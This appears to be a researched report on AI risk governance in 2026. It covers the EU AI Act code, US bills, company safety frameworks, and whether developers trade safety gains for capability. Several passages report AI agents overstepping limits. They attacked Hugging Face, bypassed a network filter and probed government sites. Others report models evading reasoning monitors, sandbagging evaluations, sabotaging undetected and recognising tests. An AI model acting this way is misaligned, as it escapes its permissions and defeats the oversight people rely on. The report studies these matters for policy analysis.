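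In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of the research section of the August Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's wider study of the company estimated that progress was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. That range includes values on both sides of the threshold, which is 2, so it leaves open whether Anthropic had crossed it. The public can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed some of the most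 important findings.

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this claim on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said in its documentation for the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since the filing is about where the company's research is heading and the documentation is about a single model.

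Once a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers it, and the two conditional promises to delay can apply, but the company doesn't have to stop. METR found that the threshold had plausibly been crossed but that the risk was still low, which shows that greater capability doesn't always bring a matching rise in risk. A rule that banned every model past the threshold would have stopped work that METR considered low in risk.

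### How an outside review scored the frameworks

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, looked for a quotation to support each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

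The review also calculated that a company would score 54 percent overall, three times the median, if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. That score varied a good deal by subject.

| Subject | Median score | Score from copying the best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
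| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by borrowing from one another, for instance by appointing a senior executive for risk, as Anthropic had. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Copying would help least with risk analysis, which includes setting a tolerated level of risk, because no company does it well. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. They mostly relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, numerical or otherwise.

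SaferAI's researchers want an explicit risk tolerance partly so that outsiders can see when a company weakens its standards. They found that some revised frameworks had become vaguer or weaker with no clear justification. They also found many hedges such as "may consider" on important steps, including pausing development, and often couldn't tell who had the final say.

The scores have limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They measure what a company promises in a document, not what it does, and they depend more on whether a commitment is present than on how good it is. Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos worked on both the review and the risk management framework it uses as its standard. That framework recommends stating risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, so a company that considers such estimates too unreliable to use will score badly on this criterion by choice.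 This is a fair objection to the low marks for missing numbers, but not to those for vague wording, since a company can describe an unacceptable outcome precisely without estimating its probability. The ranking is also out of date, because Anthropic was placed first before it wrote version 3.0.

### Which promises are ceilings

The Seoul commitment is the broadest promise framed as a ceiling. It would become a real limit if a company specified the maximum level of risk, but none of the five companies in the table has stated one as a probability. Meta's rule against releasing a high-risk model is a qualitative ceiling, as was OpenAI's 2023 rule. Anthropic's promise to contain catastrophic risk when it has a clear lead is also a ceiling, but only while the lead lasts. Each company judges its own compliance, so these promises mainly restrain companies that already want to limit themselves.

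Most of the other rules are safeguard requirements. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds trigger protections that grow stronger with capability, and xAI's limit of 1 in 20 sets a minimum strength for its refusals. Anthropic's pledge to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections is also a safeguard requirement. It is firmer than much of the rest because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. None of these rules limits how many people use a model or how many models a company releases.

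Anthropic can miss its Roadmap goals and ignore its recommendations to the industry without breaking its policy, so these are neither ceilings nor requirements. It must disclose and justify risks in its Risk Reports, whatever the level of risk. This could still restrain the company if employees, customers or governments react badly to the reports.

OpenAI has since proposed a different kind of limit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards that restrict how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit. OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity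 figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

The proposal would cap capability rather than risk, and OpenAI left open who would enforce the cap. Altman and Brockman would also let the limits rise as confidence in safety techniques grows, so the rule itself would allow developers to offset greater capability with better safeguards.

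## What the EU code and American laws require

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the European Union to manage *systemic risk*. The term covers large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, such as help with a weapons attack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

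Article 55 of the Act requires the providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that store them against attack. It does not specify how much risk may remain.

### A voluntary code for a compulsory law

A code of practice fills in much of the detail. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its rules on systemic risk are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign any of it, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

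A provider that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties as one that does. Under Article 55, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Mätzler concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, expects providers either to sign or to comply with the code's chapters in another way. The code is therefore also a benchmark for companies that have rejected it.

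Under the AI Act, regulators will assume that a provider complies if it follows a European harmonised standard. Signing the code does not earn this "presumption of conformity", although CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that it does. According to the preamble to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), following the code would not be conclusive evidence of compliance.

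### How a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable

The provider must first write a framework, at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. For each systemic risk, the framework divides models into *risk tiers* and explains which tiers are acceptable and with which safeguards. Every provider must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

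The provider then estimates the probability and severity of each risk, using tests of the model, records of past incidents, and scenarios of how the harm could occur. When it compares the results with its criteria, it must add a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, attackers get around the safeguards, or the assessment may have missed some of the model's abilities.

Finally, the provider decides whether each individual risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if they all are. Otherwise it must keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary, then strengthen the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

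Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a provider measures biological risk by how much a model raises novices' success rate on a set of laboratory tasks. Tier 2 starts at a rise of 40 percentage points and tier 3 at 60. The provider considers tier 2 acceptable with its present filter, but has no safeguards it trusts for tier 3. Its testers measure a rise of 52 points. Because they have underestimated earlier models by up to 10 points, the provider adds 10 and gets 62, which puts the model in tier 3, so it has to hold the model back. If it had added a margin of only 5 points, the total would have been 57, and it could have released the model under tier 2.

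The table shows how precise the provider has to be at each step.

| Part of the decision | What the code requires |
|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Measurable and based on capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached |
| Criteria for risks other than the four | Tiers, or other appropriate criteria if tiers don't suit the risk |
| Probability and severity | An estimate in numbers or in words, such as "moderate" or "unlikely" |
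| Effect of safeguards | Tests, including attempts to defeat them, but no minimum strength |
| Safety margin | "Appropriate" for the risk, with no figure |
| Acceptable level of risk | The provider's choice, with a justification |

Only the tiers have to be measurable, and they can be based solely on what the model can do. The probability of harm can be described in words throughout, without numbers.

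METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template based mainly on the third draft, shows what such tiers might look like. For chemical and biological weapons, its unacceptable tier covers any model whose guidance "significantly increases the likelihood of success" for non-experts attempting an attack that could kill more than 100 people. The template suggests testing for this with published benchmarks, but notes that their scores do not correspond clearly to real-world harm, so a provider could set a precise cut-off score and still have only a vague idea of the risk.

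### What changed between the drafts

The drafters at first gave providers more freedom to choose what to measure, but wanted more agreement on the limit. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, let providers define tiers by capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or the scale of use. For each risk, providers had to define a tier they would consider unacceptable, at least without safeguards. Where possible, signatories would put their tiers on a common scale and follow any AI Office guidance on which level to treat as unacceptable. A common scale could have shown whether one company accepted, for example, ten times as much risk as another.

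The third draft, published in March 2025, introduced the term "systemic risk acceptance criteria". Under the commitment's wording, comparing a risk with these criteria would "inform" the decision whether to proceed. Providers would also have to bring risks down to acceptable levels and "further reduce systemic risk as appropriate".

The final text sets a firmer condition for going ahead, since signatories "will only proceed" if they find the risks acceptable. But it no longer includes a common scale or a duty to reduce risk below the acceptable level. That duty resembled ALARP and might have limited offsetting. Without it, a provider may use all of a safety gain to offset the added risk of a more dangerous model, as long as it still finds the risk acceptable.

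Security requirements also became more flexible. The third draft required providers to meet at least RAND SL3, a published security level. In the final text, each provider sets its own security goal, but it must at least protect against insiders and a group of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The requirement to protect against such a group is among the most concrete safeguard requirements in the code.

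Civil-society groups objected most to the choice of risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, yet the third draft left discrimination and loss of privacy off its main list. Large-scale illegal discrimination was on that list in the second draft but is not in the final text. A provider therefore has to address discrimination as a systemic risk only if it concludes that its own model poses one, and it may then use criteria other than measurable tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

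Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* welcomed the third draft's acceptance criteria because they would make release decisions more transparent. It objected to two of the listed risk categories and warned that weaker transparency rules elsewhere in the draft could hurt smaller organisations. Some respondents to the first draft had opposed, as onerous, a rule that a provider's report to the AI Office match the documents it used internally. The drafters accepted that the rule might lead company lawyers to demand approval before staff could study a risk, and they dropped it. The AI Office therefore receives a justification written for a regulator, which may differ from the one that persuaded the company's managers.

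### A ceiling whose height the provider chooses

The acceptance step is structured like a risk ceiling. It applies to the risk that remains after safeguards, leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the provider, and forbids the provider to proceed if the risk is too high. But the provider decides what is too high. Suppose two companies each estimate that their model has a 0.5% yearly chance of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people. If one sets its limit at 0.1% and the other at 1%, the first must hold its model back, while the second may release one with the same estimated risk.

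Supporters argue that a limit chosen in advance still constrains providers. CSET concedes that providers set their own level but considers it critical that they do so beforehand, because they then can't adjust it to suit a release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes the same case. The argument is weaker because providers may update their frameworks at any time, provided they record how and why and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. A company that wanted to release a model above its limit could raise the limit first, though it would have to give the regulator a written reason.

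The AI Office can challenge that reason. A provider has to justify how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable, and the code defines "appropriate" criteria partly by best practice and the state of the art. This resembles the American nuclear regulator's new Part 53, under which applicants propose their own target for total risk. But a reactor can't operate until the regulator has approved it. An AI provider needs no approval and normally sends its report by the day the model goes on sale.

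The limit also applies to each model separately. The code defines "overall systemic risk" as the combined risk from a single model, so a provider with five models can accept the same level of risk five times. But the code does list the number of users as a possible source of risk, and a provider must update its report if a material change in use undermines the original justification.

The acceptance rule covers models during development and internal use as well as after release. The earlier coverage matters because models can cause harm during testing, as when an AI agent powered by two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during a test. However, the code requires a full risk assessment only before a model goes on the market and after certain later changes. Earlier in development, providers can rely on lighter tests at stages they choose.

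Under parts of the code, a provider's obligations depend on how a model compares with others rather than on the model's own risk. A provider doesn't have to arrange outside evaluations for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already found acceptable. Small gains in capability don't disqualify the new model if they add no material risk. These gains could add up if each new model became the reference for the next, as they do whenever a developer measures marginal risk against its previous model. The security rules also exempt any model less capable than one the public can already download.

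### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

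The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates them to 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests, the first of which went to companies the Commission has not named and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

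In September, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could require providers to reduce risk and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

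In October, the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies to its requests for information, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that such a request does not show that a company has broken the law. By early December, no fine or recall appeared to have followed. SaferAI and other organisations had urged the Commission to act early, and Soares quotes SaferAI's Chloé Touzet, who expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". But the Commission also has reason to be cautious, since President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced a fine on Google under a different law.

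The Commission does not appear to have published guidance on how much systemic risk is acceptable, although the code's second draft had allowed for it, and no harmonised standard seems to have settled the question. The AI Office would therefore have to judge each company's risk limit on its merits, with limited staff. When the code appeared, the experts who led its drafting recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 providers, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

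The Commission does not need a numerical limit to stop a model. Under the Act, it can require a provider to reduce risk when the Commission's own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, even if the provider considers the model acceptable. But providers have little idea in advance of how much risk would be too much.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws mainly require disclosure. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* summarised the main duties in SB 53 shortly before it passed. Developers must publish their safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report safety incidents within 15 days, share assessments confidentially with the state, and protect whistleblowers.

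SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised to keep the yearly risk of a catastrophe below 0.1%, California could penalise it for breaking that promise. But the law doesn't require a company to promise any particular level, and the threat of a fine gives it a reason to make vaguer commitments. The law's definition of catastrophic risk only determines which dangers the framework has to address.

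New York came closer to setting a ceiling. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained a similar ban.

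"Unreasonable" limits probability without a number. If a court read the word as it does in negligence cases, it might ask whether the developer had skipped a precaution that cost less than the harm it would have prevented on average:

cost of the precaution < reduction in probability × harm

If a harm would cost $1 billion, a precaution that lowers its yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 million a year. A developer that could take this precaution for $500,000 would be acting unreasonably if it refused, but a developer that would have to spend $5 million would not. As with ALARP, both could comply and leave the public with different levels of risk. Still, the ban would have let the state act against a release itself, whatever the developer had published.

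Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban, so neither state now limits the probability of a catastrophe. The Act uses California's threshold of more than 50 people and requires developers to publish frameworks. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

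Illinois has enacted its own safeguards in SB 315. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists third-party audits among the state rules that a proposed federal law would override. California's law and New York's amended Act don't require such audits, so that rule is probably Illinois's. An auditor can check whether a company follows its framework, but can enforce a limit on risk only if the framework or the law contains one.

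### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a comparable law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on what he calls "super intelligence". The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Its reported terms do not set a limit on risk.

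In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

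According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

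Novara Media reported in *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the thresholds by saying the company had taken them directly from California law. California uses them to determine which dangers a developer has to plan for and disclose. The draft also uses them to determine when the government may intervene, so in the draft they limit the regulator more than the developer.

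The word "imminent" may matter more than the number of deaths. A model that was almost certain to cause 60 deaths next week would easily qualify, but a judge might not consider the danger imminent if a model had a 10 percent chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people within five years, even though the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. According to Novara Media, officials would also have to show that only intervention could prevent the catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz called this an "absurdly high bar" and argued that passing the bill would leave people less safe than doing nothing.

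The draft's threshold applies to blocking a model, so Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) went too far in concluding that the government could not regulate a model that might kill only a few people. The draft would also require testing, safety frameworks and incident reports. Cimino said it would leave companies liable for harm and the government free to use its other tools, but he accepted that it might be time to reconsider the thresholds.

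The government has already used one such tool, export controls. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that these restrictions led to the suspension of access to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, and that access resumed on 1 July. Officials did not have to show a judge that 50 people were in imminent danger. How far they could still act this way under the draft bill would depend on how courts interpret its limits on agencies.

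When Anthropic's draft became public, Congress was out of session until after the November elections, and no member appears to have introduced it since. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a third bill. Many Democrats oppose another part of Anthropic's draft, which would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. If Congress passed the draft unchanged, developers would lose some of their existing duties to the states, and the federal government could block models, but only in an emergency.

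## Whether AI developers have spent safety gains on capability

In 2026, AI developers released more capable models with stronger safeguards. This could be offsetting, but the developers may have planned to release those models anyway. Showing offsetting requires evidence that a developer improved a safeguard, that the improvement led it to release a model or widen a model's use, and that residual risk ended up higher than it would have been without that release or wider use.

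Comparing residual risk distinguishes offsetting from a safeguard that works as intended. Suppose a filter blocks every dangerous answer that a new model could give and older models could not. The developer might not have released the model without the filter, but the release adds no risk of misuse. If the filter misses one such answer in twenty, the release adds some risk, which may still be worth taking because the new model also does useful work.

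Developers built many of their 2026 safeguards for models they were about to release. The public never had these safeguards without the new models, so any safety gain is hard to isolate. For these releases, the practical question is whether the new model raised residual risk above the level that existing models already posed.

### One model released as Fable and as Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public. In June it released a successor in two forms with the same weights. Anthropic (2026) attributed the split to the model's powerful capabilities. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

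The main difference is that Fable 5 automatically hands some requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. These include certain questions about hacking, biology and chemistry, and requests that could help someone copy Fable 5's abilities into another model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Because Opus 4.8 was already public, an attacker whose request triggers the handover gains little over what was available before.

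thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes the extra safeguards as Anthropic's solution to the problem of releasing a Mythos-class model. This is fairly good evidence that the safeguards led to the release, though it is a commentator's reading. Whether residual risk rose is less clear. Some dangerous requests may get past the filters, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes breaking the cyber safeguards as extremely difficult, which is weaker than impossible.

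The handover also does little to stop misaligned actions by the model itself. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected the two forms to be similarly aligned because they are the same underlying model. Anthropic therefore gave many more people a model with roughly the same tendencies as Mythos 5 when it released Fable 5 to everyone. A filter against misuse made that release possible, but the release increased exposure to misaligned actions, which the filter was not meant to reduce.

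Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the technical report accompanying the release, describes a model that advances the frontier in coding and problem-solving, again in two forms. The filters would therefore have to catch a larger share of dangerous requests to keep the risk the same.

The protection also depends on whether the filters are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not cover its contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic itself disclosed the lapse. The added risk may have been small, because the contractors are a much smaller group than the public and better known to the company, but for eleven months any estimate that assumed full coverage overstated the protection.

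### Astra, released after a Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for its unreleased model Astra. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. In the weeks between, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then concluded "based on that work" that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

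The safeguards therefore made the release possible under OpenAI's own rules. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to those abilities and planned wider access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the restrictions may also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

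OpenAI published several comparisons between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals when testers try to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task, without production safeguards | 56% of tests | None |
| Warnings of more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |
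| Ability to control its own written reasoning | Baseline | Greater |
| Ability to find and exploit security flaws | Baseline | Significantly greater |

The share of trick requests that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 percent, a factor of almost five. That share doesn't measure risk directly; if it did, the product of Astra's danger and its use could grow almost fivefold before the gain disappeared. One success with Astra may be far more useful to an attacker than one with Sol. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI did not measure the gains in safety and capability in a common unit, so the net change in risk can't be calculated.

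One of the safeguards also became less reliable as the model improved. OpenAI monitors Astra partly with software that reads the reasoning the model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in its reasoning, and in tests where it wasn't told to evade the monitors, it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

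Better behaviour lowers residual risk, but weaker monitoring raises it. The weaker monitoring also makes the drop in warnings harder to interpret, since a model that reveals less in its reasoning may trigger fewer warnings even if it behaves no better. However, OpenAI's monitors check the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

### Claude Opus 5 behind existing safeguards

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, is a simpler case because most of its safeguards already existed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it was much better at attacking software than Opus 4.8. On a test built from 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8 and 132 for Mythos 5. Anthropic gave Opus 5 filters like those of Fable 5 but lifted one block so that any user could ask it to find flaws in source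 code.

Anthropic lifted the block to help customers write more secure software. It kept the block on searching compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Anthropic deliberately loosened a safeguard in exchange for usefulness, but it did not present the change as a reward for better safety elsewhere, so this isn't clearly offsetting. Fable 5, a model close to Mythos 5 in ability, was also already public.

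Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of protection against biological weapons as Opus 4.8, although the new model was more capable. On a set of virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59, up from 0.47 and slightly above Mythos 5's 0.56. Anthropic argued that Mythos 5 was still the more dangerous model, citing in part a trial in which each model had to plan a protein-design campaign with limits of 24 hours and $10,000. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one of its two runs and none in the other, in which it was idle for the last eight hours.

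thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, was not persuaded, because a capable user would notice the idling and intervene. Three runs are also very few. If he is right, Opus 5 carried more biological risk than Opus 4.8 behind the same safeguards. That would be ordinary growth in capability under a fixed safeguard requirement, since Anthropic had not improved the safeguards first.

The card also describes how existing safeguards can reduce scrutiny of capability. If a model passes a threshold but the matching protections are in place, Anthropic considers that "precisely determining whether the threshold has been crossed is less consequential", and it may discuss the question in less detail. This is reasonable for a rule that only requires the protections to be present. Under a risk ceiling, a developer would still have to determine how far the model had passed the threshold, because the remaining risk depends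 on it.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 "very low" in July. It raised the rating one step to "low" in its Risk Report of 14 August, and the rating was still "low" when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

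The report covered Anthropic's models up to 15 July, so the rating got worse before Opus 5.5 existed. A developer can learn from incidents that its existing models were riskier than it had thought, even if no new model has increased the risk. The July card had also reused the verdict from an April assessment of Mythos Preview, on the grounds that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and no worse aligned. Part of the difference between July and September is therefore probably a correction of the earlier estimate.

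Risk had been rising within the "very low" label for months. In February Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April it also rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low", but higher than for its previous models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same label in June and noted that the risk was higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The label might have stayed the same even if the risk had doubled each time.

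Terms such as "low" and "very low" are only loosely comparable between documents. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 described the model's level of misaligned *behaviour* as "low", based on automated tests, while the system card rated the *risk* "very low". The card's summary gave the risk as "low" until Anthropic corrected it on 25 June. The August report covers three kinds of catastrophe, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic developed a formal model mainly for misalignment. A "low" for misalignment and a "low" for biological weapons therefore rest on different kinds of analysis.

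Anthropic's policy does not promise to keep alignment risk at "very low", so no fixed limit applied to the change. Such a promise would have obliged the company to reduce the risk or withdraw models after the August finding. Anthropic did not slow development broadly after the report.

Anthropic's models were behaving better on the company's own tests, and it described Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date, but it left the risk rating unchanged. thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that risk is rising because capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques. If the better techniques caused the faster growth in capability, that growth would seem to have more than cancelled their safety benefit. If competition would have driven capability up anyway, the techniques have kept risk lower than it would otherwise be.

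Wider use can raise the total in the same way. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to reach services without permission, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored responses, a rate similar to that of Mythos 5. At exactly 1 in 10,000, a million responses a day would include 100 such attempts, and ten million would include 1,000.

### Pauses and models held back

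Developers also gave up capability for safety in 2026. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for longer. On 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, it restarted the large run it had paused.

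OpenAI's 2025 framework did not clearly require this pause. OpenAI had promised safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and it did not confirm that Astra had reached that level until 1 September. Even if the company treated its suspicion in August as enough to trigger the rule, the rule required safeguards and left the length of any pause to OpenAI's judgement.

A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

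Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that developers always spend safety gains on capability, because OpenAI gave up a planned commercial release. A fixed limit on risk does not appear to have forced either decision.

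Anthropic held models back too. It had no plans to release an internal model it called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. It had also kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, although it said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. The company can reverse both voluntary decisions without breaking a rule.

The pauses are not strong evidence against offsetting, because Wilde's theory also predicts that drivers slow down when the road looks dangerous and speed up again when it looks safe. OpenAI slowed down after an alarming incident, improved its safeguards and resumed the large run. A developer with a target level of risk would do this, but so would a careful developer that intended to keep most of the safety gain. An observer could tell them apart only by knowing how much risk OpenAI was willing to accept when it resumed.

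### No comparison group

The seat belt studies could compare American states that passed laws in different years. A similar comparison is hard for frontier AI because there are only a few developers, and they copy one another's safeguards and release models within weeks of one another. Without its new cyber safeguards in September 2026, OpenAI might have released Astra anyway, released a weaker version or waited, and nobody can observe which it would have done. Internal records of what managers considered might help, but developers mostly use system cards to explain why the final decision was acceptable.

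Developers also rate their own risk, and outsiders have questioned some of the ratings. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* similarly questions the model's "very low" alignment risk rating, partly because the model may recognise when it is being tested and because similar AI models do the judging. It does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. But if the risk ratings before and after a release are both uncertain, the change in risk is even more uncertain.

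thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming information that it did not have to reveal. This openness complicates comparisons between companies, since a developer that reports its lapses may look riskier than one that keeps quiet.

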